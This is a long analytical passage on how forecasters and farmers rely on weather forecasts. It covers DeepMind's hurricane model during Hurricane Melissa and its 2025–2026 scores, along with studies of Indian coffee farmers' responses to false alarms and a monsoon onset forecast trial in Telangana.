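On the morning of 25 October, Melissa was still a tropical storm with winds of 60 knots. Papin reported that about 40 of the 50 ensemble members reached Category 5, but he wrote, "I am not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty". A storm that passes too close to Jamaica's mountains weakens, so its track affects its intensity. He predicted a peak of 135 knots and a landfall in Jamaica as a strong Category 4 hurricane, possibly the strongest direct hit on the island on record. He said Category 5 remained possible.

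Six hours later he forecast Category 5. DeepMind's share had not changed, but other evidence had. Melissa's winds had reached 80 knots, and a satellite pass showed a ring around its centre that often precedes rapid strengthening. The models' tracks were closer together, which reduced the doubt he had given as his reason for waiting. One of NOAA's regional physics-based models now also predicted a Category 5 peak. That night another forecaster, Beven, kept the peak at 140 knots. His *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 19* (2025) cites the regional hurricane models and does not mention DeepMind.

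Papin's forecast that morning was consistent with an 80% chance of Category 5, because the official forecast gives one wind speed for each time and the ensemble members did not all peak together. If one member has winds of 150 knots in the morning and 120 in the evening, and another has the reverse, both reach Category 5, but their average is 135 knots at both times, just below Category 5. Papin's forecast was closer to DeepMind's ensemble mean than to the other guidance. He had also justified using DeepMind's model by its record, describing it as among the season's best for both track and intensity.

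The delay also did little harm. The two forecasts differed by 5 knots, while the centre's average intensity error two days ahead was almost 14 knots that season. In its morning discussion, the centre told Jamaicans to finish all preparations that day and reported what share of the ensemble reached Category 5, which the single official figure could not show. In the evening discussion, it noted that a Category 4 and a Category 5 landfall differ little in their effects.

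Melissa struck southwestern Jamaica on 28 October with winds of 185 mph (160 knots), well into Category 5, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025). The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026) reports that the centre's final analysis put the storm's peak at 190 mph, or about 165 knots, and that it caused 45 deaths and an estimated $8.8 billion in losses in Jamaica. Both of Papin's forecasts on 25 October were too low, by 30 and 25 knots.

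Even so, the centre did well compared with the models. Reinhart, a forecaster there, reports in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that the official forecasts of Melissa's intensity had smaller errors than all the guidance up to four days ahead. DeepMind's model was the best guidance for track, equal to the official forecast or slightly better. Reinhart also credits the centre with nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. That is a little generous, because Papin's first Category 5 forecast, issued 68 hours before landfall, had the winds falling back to 130 knots (Category 4) before the storm reached Jamaica.

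DeepMind writes that its model helped the centre make a historic forecast, and Papin's discussions support this. They also show that he relied on aircraft, satellites and physics-based models, so it is hard to say how much the forecast would have differed without DeepMind's model. One storm is also weak evidence of whether the ensemble's 80% probability was accurate. If events to which the model gives an 80% chance happened only half the time, Category 5 would still have been unsurprising. That outcome is only 1.6 times as likely if the true rate is 80% as it is if the true rate is 50%.

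### The scores for 2025 and 2026

A whole season is better evidence. The table gives average track errors for 2025, in nautical miles, from Cangialosi and colleagues. Within each ocean basin, the errors for the official forecast and the model cover the same cases.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
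| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind's mean "slightly outperformed" the official forecast in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours. The margin looks small in skill scores but larger as a percentage reduction in error. Two days ahead, DeepMind's mean had a skill of 78% and the official forecast 74%, but the error of DeepMind's mean was 16% smaller. From one to three days ahead, the error was 15% to 18% smaller.

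The figures for five-day forecasts deserve less weight. In the Atlantic, they come from 59 forecasts of at most 11 storms, and forecasts issued six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. The centre's 3% advantage could easily be due to chance.

DeepMind's model and the official forecast were much closer in accuracy on intensity. In the centre's Atlantic figures, the model was ahead at three of the eight forecast periods (36, 48 and 60 hours), level at 72 hours and behind at the other four. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at all eight. These figures don't match a 2026 Local 10 report that the model had beaten the official intensity forecast in most forecast periods.

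These results partly conflict with Hogsett's answers in the Q&A. He urged readers to focus on the official forecast because it was the most skilful and consistent, "surpassing any individual model forecast". He was referring to results over many storms, and the official Atlantic track forecast did beat every individual model in a comparison covering the 2023 to 2025 seasons. But that comparison excluded DeepMind's model, which had run for only one of those seasons, and his claim is wrong for track forecasts in 2025.

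DeepMind's lead continued in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives Franklin's scores for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's, and the gap was largest at five days. The two were about equally accurate on intensity, and the HCCA consensus did better than either. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that DeepMind was still ahead on track in mid-October, based on Franklin's preliminary figures for the season.

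The people who keep these scores are not entirely independent of the model, because DeepMind lists Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez as co-authors on its 2026 paper in *Nature*. But track errors are simple to calculate, and anyone with the archived forecasts can check them.

### Under-reliance or steadiness

Forecasters see the model's output before issuing their own forecast. If they had copied its track every time in 2025, their average errors would have been smaller at most lead times. They may rely on the model too little, or they may knowingly accept somewhat larger errors to keep their forecast steadier.

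A simple calculation suggests that forecasters gave DeepMind's track too little weight. In several of the Melissa discussions, Papin described the official track as roughly a blend of DeepMind's mean and HCCA. On average, the midpoint between two predicted positions can't be further from the storm than the average of their two errors. Three days ahead in the Atlantic, DeepMind's average error was 66.5 nautical miles and HCCA's was 87.4, so an even blend would have missed by an average of no more than 77. The official forecast missed by 81.4. Over the whole season, the blend would have been more accurate than the official forecast at every range up to three days, assuming both models' forecasts were available in time.

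Forecasters had good reason for caution in 2025, because the model was new and nobody could know in June how it would perform by November. That reason is weaker in 2026. DeepMind's lead at five days was about 6% when the two basins in the 2025 report are combined, compared with as much as 30% by September 2026. The two figures cover different storms, and the later one includes the central Pacific, but there is no sign that a year's experience closed the gap.

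Consistency from one forecast to the next is harder to assess. Michael Lowry, Local 10's hurricane specialist, writes that the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because each forecast can set off costly decisions such as evacuations. An official can't easily move an evacuation order to another county six hours later, then back again six hours after that. Cangialosi and colleagues found that from 2023 to 2025, official forecasts four and five days ahead were more consistent than those of the leading physics-based models and of HCCA, but they did not include DeepMind's model in the comparison.

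Hurricane Lowell brushed the western Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in September 2026. In the three days before its closest approach, its track shifted well to the east, which suddenly exposed those islands to a possible direct hit. DeepMind's model had by far the smallest average track error for the storm, but its early forecasts jumped erratically, while the official forecast moved gradually east. Franklin judged that the official forecast settled on the right track sooner and was more consistent about timing. The official forecast may therefore have been more useful to someone deciding when to close a harbour on Kauaʻi, despite its larger average error.

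A steadier forecast is not always less accurate, though. Moving only partway toward the model's latest run helps when the model's jumps are mostly noise and hurts when they reflect new information. Suppose the model's predicted landfall moves 60 miles east in a single run and the forecaster moves hers 30. If the next run moves back, she has avoided half of an unnecessary change, but if the shift was real, her forecast is 30 miles behind.

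Researchers could use the archived forecasts to help separate the two explanations. They could smooth DeepMind's tracks until they were as steady as the official ones and then score them. If the smoothed tracks still had smaller errors than the official ones, steadiness would not explain the gap. Researchers could also check whether the official forecast tends to move toward the position DeepMind's model gave six hours earlier. If forecasters had given the model its proper weight the first time, their next change would not be predictable from that earlier position.

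Larger errors also count against the centre, which has a formal target for the error in its Atlantic track forecasts two days ahead. In 2025 the target was 52 nautical miles, and the centre missed it by 1.4 nautical miles. An error reduction close to DeepMind's 16% margin would have met it comfortably.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Steadiness helped in one storm, Lowell, but the comparison with an even blend suggests that the forecasters could have given DeepMind's track more weight in 2025. They have better reason to overrule it on intensity, particularly in the short term. Aircraft fly into many storms and measure winds that a model with a 28 km grid can't represent. In the Atlantic, the official 12-hour intensity forecasts had an error of 6.1 knots, compared with 7.1 knots for DeepMind's.

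### Hurricane Isaias

Hurricane Isaias came ashore at Destin, in the Florida panhandle, on 9 October 2026 as a Category 2 hurricane. The physics-based models had favoured a weaker, slower storm hitting near Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models predicted a stronger, faster one heading for Alabama or Florida. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the location. The European and American physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least a day late. People who planned around that timing would have had at least a day less to prepare than they expected.

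Lowry reports these results from HurriLab, a weather technology company. HurriLab gave better scores to ensembles whose members were close to both the storm's actual track and each other, adjusting for the number of members. DeepMind's models scored best, followed by the European and American AI ensembles, with the physics-based ensembles far behind.

Hogsett, who founded HurriLab in June 2026, previously led the integration of AI models at the hurricane centre. He says that forecasting seems to be seeing "a big jump in skill compared to the past few decades". His experience makes him well placed to judge, but he helped to introduce the models he is assessing and now runs a business in the field. While at the centre, he said in the Q&A that it did not like to judge a model's value by its success or failure in a single storm, and that caution is still sound.

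Agreement among the AI models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because DeepMind's and the European centre's models both learned from the same European reconstruction of past weather and may share some of its faults. In the Q&A, Hogsett called AI and physics-based models complementary because they make different kinds of errors. When both kinds agree, as they did about Melissa's strength on the evening of 25 October, a forecaster has better grounds for confidence than when several AI models agree with each other.

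### Other AI models and record-breaking weather

DeepMind's success is little evidence of how well another AI model predicts a hurricane's strength. In 2025 the European centre's AI model, AIFS, predicted hurricane tracks more accurately than both the centre's physics-based model and the official American forecast, but its intensity forecasts had essentially no skill. A forecaster who trusted its wind forecasts because its track forecasts were good would have expected storms far weaker than the real ones.

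Lowry attributes much of the weakness to training data. AIFS learned from a coarse reconstruction of past weather that blurs the strongest winds, and training to reduce average error tends to weaken the predicted storms further. DeepMind avoided the problem by also training its model on recorded hurricane intensities.

In August 2026 the European centre introduced a correction that reduced the model's intensity error by a factor of three when applied to the 2025 forecasts. The correction applies only to the model's single main forecast, not to the ensemble that professional forecasters prefer, so Lowry advised them to stay wary of the ensemble's wind forecasts for the rest of the 2026 season.

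Some output from DeepMind's own technology calls for similar caution. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared FGN, the design behind DeepMind's hurricane model, with the European physics-based ensemble. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, FGN placed more probability on the storm's actual positions than the European ensemble did. FGN also lost track of storms less often. An identifiable storm appeared in 79% of its members, compared with 66% of the European ensemble's.

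But in forecasts up to several days ahead, the strongest winds on FGN's weather maps were too weak, and the physics-based ensemble was more accurate. The spread of FGN's members also did not reliably match the real uncertainty. The weak winds on the maps are consistent with the hurricane centre's intensity scores, because DeepMind's hurricane model predicts a storm's maximum wind separately. A forecaster who reads the wind off the map could still underestimate a storm even when the same system has predicted its maximum wind well.

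Researchers disagree about how well AI models predict extreme weather more generally. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, cite one recent study that found AI models worse than physics-based ones at predicting record heat, cold and wind, and another that found them slightly better at the most extreme 5% of heat and wind. To find out why the results differed, they compared three AI models and the European centre's physics-based model on the same cases from 2022. They counted an event as extreme if it broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and calendar month.

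The ranking depended on the score. The physics-based model tended to do better when the researchers looked only at occasions when a record was broken, while the AI models generally did better on scores that also counted false alarms. The AI models predicted extremes too rarely and so missed more of them, whereas the physics-based model predicted them more often and gave more false alarms.

Neither kind of score is neutral. A score that covers only the days when records fell rewards a model for predicting records all the time, because it ignores false alarms. One of the alternatives penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. By the cost-loss rule, a user who can protect cheaply against a large loss may be better served by the physics-based model, even where the AI model has the better overall score.

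The three AI models in this test were older and produced single forecasts, not ensembles, so the results don't carry over directly to DeepMind's hurricane model. But they suggest that part of the problem can be fixed. Biegert and colleagues found that the differences in score came mainly from poor calibration. The AI forecasts indicated fairly well when an extreme was more likely, but the predicted values were too mild. Developers can correct this kind of error after the model has run, as the European centre did for hurricane winds. Until they do, forecasters have to adjust the values themselves.

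## Coffee farmers in India after a false alarm

Unlike hurricane forecasters, who can look up a model's scores, a farmer who starts using a new forecast mostly has to watch whether the rain comes. In *Weathering Climate Change*, Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025) followed coffee farmers in the southern Indian state of Karnataka through their first months with a telephone forecast service and measured how their use of it changed after an error.

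A forecasting company, the Climate Forecast Applications Network, produced the forecasts by statistically correcting the output of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for the region. The forecasts did not come from machine learning, so the study is evidence about how people learn to rely on a forecast service, however the forecasts are made. Farmers heard the forecasts by phone and could not have told from listening whether machine learning had produced them.

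### The forecast service

Precision Development (PxD), a non-profit organisation, and the Coffee Board of India already ran a telephone advice service for coffee growers. In April 2024 they began adding automated calls every five days, each forecasting rain for the next five days. In some villages the calls gave a probability and an amount, such as a 70% chance of rain with one inch expected, while in others they gave only the amount. An introductory call quoted the forecasts' record over the previous six years and warned that a forecast is not a guarantee. When the researchers had described a weekly version to farmers the year before, they quoted a record of 92% in one district and 96% in another.

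Farmers in the region had reason to be wary of forecasts. The Hindu's *‘Wrong weather forecast’ puts coffee crop in Karnataka at risk* describes how growers cut back their shade trees one year because the national weather agency had predicted an early monsoon. By 17 June the rain had still not come, and the young berries were exposed to the sun. Of the 1,212 farmers whom Surendra and colleagues surveyed in 2023, 91% already received forecasts, but only about a third trusted them. Nearly all were still willing to pay for the new service, offering an average of 25.55 rupees ($0.30) a month, about three times what it would cost to run at full scale.

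### Reactions to errors in a game

Before the service started, the same 1,212 farmers played games for small sums of money. In one, they saw the chance of rain in two villages, advised a trader where to sell tea, umbrellas or cold drinks, and staked between one and five points on their choice. A random draw then decided the weather using the stated probability, so a 90% forecast brought rain nine times out of ten, and chance alone decided which farmers saw a forecast fail.

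Farmers picked the better village 87.5% of the time when the forecast in the previous round had come true. After a failed forecast, they did so about 3 percentage points less often and staked 0.2 to 0.3 points less, from an average of 4.2. The smaller stakes are reasonable, since a farmer could not be sure that the game's stated probabilities were true. The worse choices show a small amount of under-reliance, because even a farmer who doubts the forecasts should pick the village with the better odds, unless he thinks the forecasts are worse than chance.

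### Reactions to errors in the real service

The main evidence comes from the phone records of 27,120 farmers. Surendra and colleagues counted a forecast as a false alarm if it put the chance of rain at 50% or more and satellite data showed no rain. They then checked whether the farmer answered the next call.

The causal argument relies on false alarms being random. When a well-calibrated forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, no rain falls about three times in ten, and nothing about the farmers determines which three. Farmers who have just had a false alarm should therefore be much like those who have not, so a difference in how often they answer should be due to the false alarm.

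This is weaker evidence than a true experiment would give. A false alarm also means five dry days, which can themselves affect interest in the phone service. In earlier monsoon seasons, farmers' own calls to the advice line rose by 29% after an unusually dry week. The researchers adjusted for recent rainfall, the week and the location, but they do not list an adjustment for the stated chance of rain, which a strict comparison would hold fixed. A forecast error also affects everyone in an area at once. The forecasts covered 21 squares, each about 18 km across, so the roughly 343,000 calls reflect far fewer separate forecast errors. The researchers allowed for this in their margins of error, but 21 is a small number, and neighbouring squares share much of their weather.

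The table shows the change in the share of calls that farmers answered after a false alarm. After a correct forecast, they answered about 60%.

| Farmers | Change after a false alarm (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All | −9.2 |
| All, each compared with their own usual rate | −4.5 |
| First five forecasts all correct | −8.3 |
| At least one error in the first five | −12.9 |
| Areas with more variable rainfall | −6.2 |
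| Areas with less variable rainfall | −11.1 |
| Received probabilities | −9.8 |
| Received amounts only | −8.3 |

The study's headline finding, that farmers were 15% less likely to answer after a false alarm, comes from the first row. In the second row, the drop is about 7%. This should be the better estimate because it removes lasting differences between farmers, and *Lab-in-the-field and Weather Forecast Service Experiment with Coffee Farmers*, the summary by the service's operator, PxD, also gives the smaller figure. But Surendra and colleagues describe the calculations behind the remaining rows as making the same correction, and all of those drops are larger than 4.5 points. The safest conclusion is that the drop was between 7% and 15%.

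Farmers reacted less to errors that were harder to see. The drop was only 1 to 3 points when the researchers also counted a forecast as a false alarm if some rain fell, but less than predicted. The drop was about 3 points after rain that the service had not predicted, but such misses were rare because most of the calls came during the monsoon.

### Which farmers reacted most

The drop was about 5 points larger for growers of Arabica, the more weather-sensitive kind of coffee, than for other farmers. It was 3 points larger for farmers who disliked risk and nearly 2 points larger for those without working irrigation.

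Part of the reason is that a false alarm about rain can lose a coffee grower more than the time spent sheltering from a storm that never comes. Growers often want the rain, because their plants need an inch or two in spring to blossom and fertiliser needs moist soil. If a grower spreads fertiliser because the service predicts rain and none falls, the fertiliser may be wasted, and he can't put that right without irrigation.

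Farmers with more at stake had more reason to be annoyed by a false alarm, but they also stood to lose more if they stopped listening to a forecast that is usually right. They may also have watched more closely whether each forecast came true.

Farmers in areas with variable rainfall were more tolerant of a false alarm. Surendra and colleagues take this as a sign that people value forecasts more where the climate is less predictable. In support, they report that showing farmers a short video about climate change before the games raised the share who later answered at least one forecast call from 95% to about 98%. But the video had no clear effect on the share of calls they answered after that. A simpler explanation is that farmers used to erratic rain are less surprised by a wrong forecast, and so infer less from it about the service.

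### What answering a call shows about trust

A farmer who doesn't answer a call has not necessarily lost trust in the forecasts. He may be working among the bushes or out of signal. He can ring the service later to hear the latest forecast, or ask a neighbour, since 79% of the users surveyed passed forecasts on. A review by the Innovation Commission (2025) also finds that farmers share forecasts with their neighbours, and that whole communities benefit even when only some members receive them. The fall in answered calls may therefore exaggerate the fall in use. Answered calls don't prove that farmers rely on the forecasts either, because a farmer can listen and then do as he had planned.

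The measure does have one strength. A farmer can't know the forecast before he picks up, so his decision to answer can't depend on whether he likes the prediction and instead reflects what he expects from the service in general.

Surendra and colleagues also surveyed about 600 users by phone. After a correct forecast, 54% said they had relied on the service for farm decisions in the past month. After a false alarm, the share was 14.5 percentage points lower. Part of that difference must come from how farmers remembered the month, because one bad forecast in the last few days can't change decisions they made three weeks earlier. Reliance on forecasts from any source did not fall, so farmers may have turned to other forecasts. Stated trust in the service changed by only 3 points, well within the range of chance, though the change was larger when the researchers counted any shortfall of rain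 as a false alarm.

Trust can also be fairly high among people who skip many calls. PxD's *Precision Forecasting* reports that 76% of farmers expressed confidence in the service and 79% used the forecasts to plan work such as pruning.

### Whether the reaction was too strong

Surendra and colleagues describe the farmers' learning with a simple formula. After each forecast,

new trust = (1 − w) × old trust + w × result.

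Trust runs from 0 to 1, and the result is 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. The weight w shrinks as the farmer gains experience. In the researchers' illustration, it is 0.2 for the first forecast, 0.1 for the second and 0.02 for the tenth. A second formula converts trust into the chance that a farmer answers a call, which is 50% when trust is 0.5 and changes steeply around that point. Suppose a farmer starts at 0.5. If the first forecast is wrong, his trust falls to 0.4 and his chance of answering the next call falls from 50% to 27%. If his trust has reached 0.6 by the tenth forecast, an error lowers his chance of answering only from 73% to 71%.

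The formula describes how farmers may learn rather than how they rationally should. After ten forecasts, it still gives the first almost seven times as much weight as the tenth, whereas the order would make no difference to an ideal learner.

In the phone records, the drop after a false alarm was 36% smaller among farmers whose first five forecasts had all been correct. The researchers conclude that early experience has a lasting effect, but an ideal learner would also react less after a clean start, because the service has a better record. In the first section's example of a good and a mediocre service, a new miss lowers the accuracy a user should expect by 2.6 points after five hits, and by 3.4 points after four hits and a miss. The first drop is about a quarter smaller, which is not far from the farmers' 36%. A bad start also had only a small effect here. Farmers whose first forecast was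 a false alarm later answered only 1 to 1.5 percentage points fewer of their calls than those whose first forecast was correct.

The more a farmer trusts the accuracy record the operator quoted, the less one false alarm should change his estimate of the service's accuracy. If he gives the claimed 92% the same weight as ten forecasts he has seen himself, one error should lower his estimate to about 84%. If he gives it the weight of fifty, his estimate should fall only to 90%. In either case, the service is still worth hearing if answering costs nothing.

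But answering a call can interrupt a job. The farmers had offered about 6 rupees (7 US cents) for each weekly forecast, so many may have found it barely worth the interruption, and a little doubt could have led them to skip the call. Skipping calls probably had a small downside too. In a survey of 334 farmers, those who received the forecasts were right about the coming rain more often than those who did not, by 15 points, though a gap of that size could be due to chance in so small a sample.

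The drop looks more like ordinary learning than like the algorithm aversion in Dietvorst's experiments. Of every 100 farmers, about 61 answered after a correct forecast and 51 to 56 after a false alarm. The signs of overreaction are the poorer choices in the game and the stronger response among farmers with the most to gain from listening.

### False alarms in tornado warnings

Most research on false alarms concerns warnings of danger, and its results are less consistent. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim et al., 2019) reports that about three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. If people reacted to each one as the coffee farmers did, few would still take shelter.

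There is some evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes in areas with different records of false alarms. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, it estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, with other measured factors held constant. Places with many false alarms may still differ in ways the researchers did not measure. Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and, contrary to earlier research, found less reason to worry that false alarms make the public complacent.

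People often don't know how many false alarms they have had. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people define a false alarm very differently, and that a county's actual false alarm rate does not predict the rate its residents perceive. A tornado can miss one town and hit the next, and people in the first may never learn whether the warning was right. A coffee farmer knows whether it rained on his own land, which may be why his reaction shows up so clearly in the records.

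Forecasters can reduce false alarms by warning only when they are surer, but they will then miss more storms. *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2017) reported that American forecasters had done this. Under the cost-loss rule, a higher threshold for warnings makes sense only if the harm false alarms do to later responses outweighs the harm from the extra misses.

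### Why probabilities did not prevent the drop

Another possible remedy is to state the uncertainty, so that people are less likely to take the forecast as a promise. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, argued that this works. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes one such experiment, in which 304 students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 120 winter days. Each day they either paid $1,000 to salt the roads or risked a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Some saw only the predicted temperature, while others also saw the chance of freezing. The forecasts' average error was about 3.3°F for half of the game and 6.5°F for the other half.

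Larger forecast errors led to worse decisions in both groups, but the effect was smaller for students who saw the chance of freezing as well as the temperature. Among students who saw the accurate forecasts first, the larger errors added about $260 a day to the expected cost of poor decisions for this group, and about $380 for those who saw only temperatures.

Adding probabilities to forecasts also seems to work better than reducing false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants received computerized advice on when to salt roads. Slightly reducing false alarms had no significant effect on whether they followed the advice or on how well they decided, but adding a probability to the advice improved both. However, the study tested only a narrow range of false alarm rates. LeClerc gives rates of 53% to 68% for an experiment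 of this design, so even at the lowest rate, more than half of the recommendations to salt were wrong.

Coffee farmers who received probabilities were no more forgiving of a false alarm than farmers who heard only an amount, contrary to what this evidence would suggest. Their answering fell by 9.8 points after a false alarm, compared with 8.3 points in the other group, a difference small enough to be chance.

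The two studies measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. In LeClerc's experiment, probabilities kept decisions from worsening as much when errors grew. They also raised trust overall, but he found no sign that they reduced the fall in trust as errors grew. Whether a farmer answers the phone probably reflects his trust more than the quality of his decisions. The phone records also measured whether farmers stopped receiving forecasts, which the students in the experiment could not do.

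Early errors mattered in the laboratory too. When students saw the inaccurate forecasts first, probabilities no longer improved their decisions. They also rated their trust in the later, accurate forecasts at 2.4 out of 5, compared with 2.9 among students who saw the accurate ones first. Fatigue or running out of virtual money may explain some of that gap.

The farmers may also have found the probabilities hard to interpret. Among those who had no training before the games, only 16% interpreted weather forecasts correctly in a test. Some farmers watched a 13.5-minute video, part of which explained probability with everyday examples. It slightly improved their answers to general probability questions but did not help them interpret forecasts. Most farmers could still tell which of two villages had the better chance of rain, which only requires comparing two numbers. To excuse a failed 70%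 forecast, a farmer has to know that three in ten such forecasts should fail.

Giving a probability also excuses a wrong forecast only when that probability is modest. During the monsoon, the chance of some rain within five days must often have been very high. If five dry days followed such a forecast, a farmer who understands probability should doubt the service more than one who does not.

### Calls that explained the forecasts

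In a briefing, the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) advises agencies to reduce scepticism about warnings by being open with the public. Surendra and colleagues tested something similar in 391 villages where farmers received forecasts as probabilities. They randomly chose about half the villages to get an extra recorded call every two weeks from mid-August to mid-October 2024. The message explained that an 80% chance of rain means rain eight times out of ten, and that forecasts would sometimes be wrong.

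The explanatory calls slightly reduced farmers' reaction to errors. For every 10-point rise in the share of forecasts that had been wrong, the share of forecast calls that farmers answered fell by 9.9 percentage points without the explanations and 9.2 points with them. But the extra calls also lowered the share answered by about 3 points overall. The researchers' estimates imply that the explanations would have lowered it at any level of accuracy, by 7.7 points among farmers who had seen no errors and by 0.3 points if every forecast had been wrong.

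Farmers who got the extra calls also answered fewer of the ordinary calls about growing coffee, which had nothing to do with rain. They were probably tired of getting calls, and an explanation inside the forecast call might have worked better.

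## Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Farmers can check a forecast of the monsoon's start only once a year, after they have already decided how much land to prepare and which seed to buy. A coffee grower in Karnataka, by comparison, finds out within five days whether a rain forecast was right. In Telangana, a state in south-central India, about 80% of the year's rain falls in the monsoon season. The rains usually start in early or mid-June, but the date varies from year to year with a standard deviation of about 20 days.

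An early monsoon means a longer growing season. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) estimate from Indian harvest records for 1997 to 2022 that a monsoon three weeks late lowers rice yields by 2% to 3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2% to 8.6%. (These figures follow from the paper's regressions; its introduction gives higher ones.) No forecast can prevent those losses, but a good one can prevent further losses from planning for the wrong date. As J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* explains, a farmer who expects early rain may plant more land and costlier crops than a short season can repay, while one who expects late rain may plant too little in a good year. Sowing after the first showers is also risky, because a long dry spell may follow and kill the crop.

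Indian farmers have had little useful information about when the monsoon will arrive. The India Meteorological Department (IMD), the national weather agency, forecasts about two weeks ahead when the monsoon will reach Kerala, in the far south, but that date has almost no correlation with onset in the rest of the country. Fewer than 10% of the farmers in Burlig's study got information about the coming season from the government or its farm advisers, and most relied on other farmers.

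### The Telangana trial

In 2022 Burlig and colleagues randomly divided 250 villages in Telangana into three groups. They offered farmers in 100 villages a forecast of the monsoon's onset, offered those in 50 villages insurance that paid out if the monsoon was late, and offered the remaining 100 villages neither. About 1,240 households took part.

The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, about 40 days before the rains. It uses a statistical method to detect signs of the monsoon's onset in climate data from the preceding months. Farmers heard that it had been within a week of the true start in 37 of the past 50 years, including all of the last ten. To make it credible, the researchers worked with ICRISAT, a crop research institute well known in the state. The forecast for 2022 put the start between 11 and 19 June, followed by a dry spell until 29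 June and then continuous rain. This forecast of a near-average year proved correct.

Before giving anyone the forecast, the researchers measured when each farmer expected the monsoon to start. An interviewer handed the farmer ten beans to spread over the year's *kartes*, local periods of about two weeks. The farmer first laid out the beans to show when the monsoon had started in each of the past ten years, one bean per year. He then said whether this year's monsoon would be early, on time or late, and moved the beans to match. Three beans on one karte meant that he saw a 30% chance of the monsoon starting in it. Some farmers expected the rains up to four weeks earlier than others did, and farmers in the same village often disagreed.

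The researchers repeated the task a few weeks later. In the villages with neither product, farmers' expected date was on average 0.70 kartes, or about ten days, from the forecast date. In the forecast villages, the gap was 26% smaller. About 88% of the farmers there had accepted the forecast, so those who received it moved roughly 30% of the way toward it, which is about the usual figure in the earlier research that Logg and colleagues describe.

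The farmers moved a third of the way toward the forecast, which was too little by the first section's rule for weighing advice. A typical farmer's beans had a standard deviation of about 13 days. The forecast was within a week of the truth in 37 years out of 50, which implies a standard deviation of about 6 days if its errors follow a bell curve. The best weight on the forecast would then be about 0.8. But the farmers had only the interviewers' word for this record, much of which came from applying the method to past years and not from forecasts issued in advance. Moving a third of the way was a reasonable start for people who had never seen the forecast work.

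### Good news and bad news

*Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2024), the study's earlier version, describes a forecast of an average monsoon as bad news for farmers who expect early rain and good news for those who expect late rain. The researchers divided the farmers into thirds by when they had expected the rain, and compared each third with farmers in the villages without forecasts who had similar expectations. The table gives the effect of the forecast offer, as reported in the 2025 version.

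| What farmers had expected | Land cultivated | Spending on seed, labour and other inputs | Share growing a cash crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon (bad news) | −22% | −9% | +1.5 points |
| Average monsoon (no news) | −3% | −4% | +4.5 points |
| Late monsoon (good news) | +21% | +31% | +17 points |

The top and bottom rows differ by more than chance could plausibly explain on all three measures, although the 9% cut in spending on its own could easily be chance. An average over all the farmers would have hidden the effect, since land fell by only 6% overall and spending rose by 2%. A survey asking whether farmers had changed their plans would also have misled, because the middle third already expected the right date, and for them appropriate reliance on the forecast meant keeping their plans.

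The effect on profits is less clear because floods hit the area in early July. Farmers who received good news planted more but earned no more than similar farmers without the forecast. Among the 46% of farmers who reported no flood losses, those with good news produced 57% more, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. Across all the forecast villages, food consumption per person rose by 7% and an index of economic well-being rose by 0.06 standard deviations. Both effects are statistically significant, but the effect on food consumption is no longer significant once the researchers adjust for the number of outcomes they examined.

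The flood did not seem to reduce farmers' trust in the forecast, which had predicted only when the rains would start. After the monsoon had arrived, farmers hit by the flood rated their trust in the forecast at an average of 7.1 on a scale of 1 to 10, and the others rated it at 6.8. Trust also rose substantially over the season. One more success should have added little to a record of 37 out of 50, so farmers had probably not fully believed that record at first.

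### What a forecast has to beat

Farmers in the villages without forecasts also changed their minds between the two visits. On average, they came to expect the monsoon about ten days later than they had at first, most likely because some of the earlier dates had passed without rain.

Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, build this kind of learning into the standard a forecast must meet. Forecasters usually compare a new model with the historical record, such as the average date of onset. Late in a dry June, that date may have passed, but a farmer can see from her dry field that the monsoon is still to come. Aitken and colleagues therefore compare models with what they call evolving expectations.

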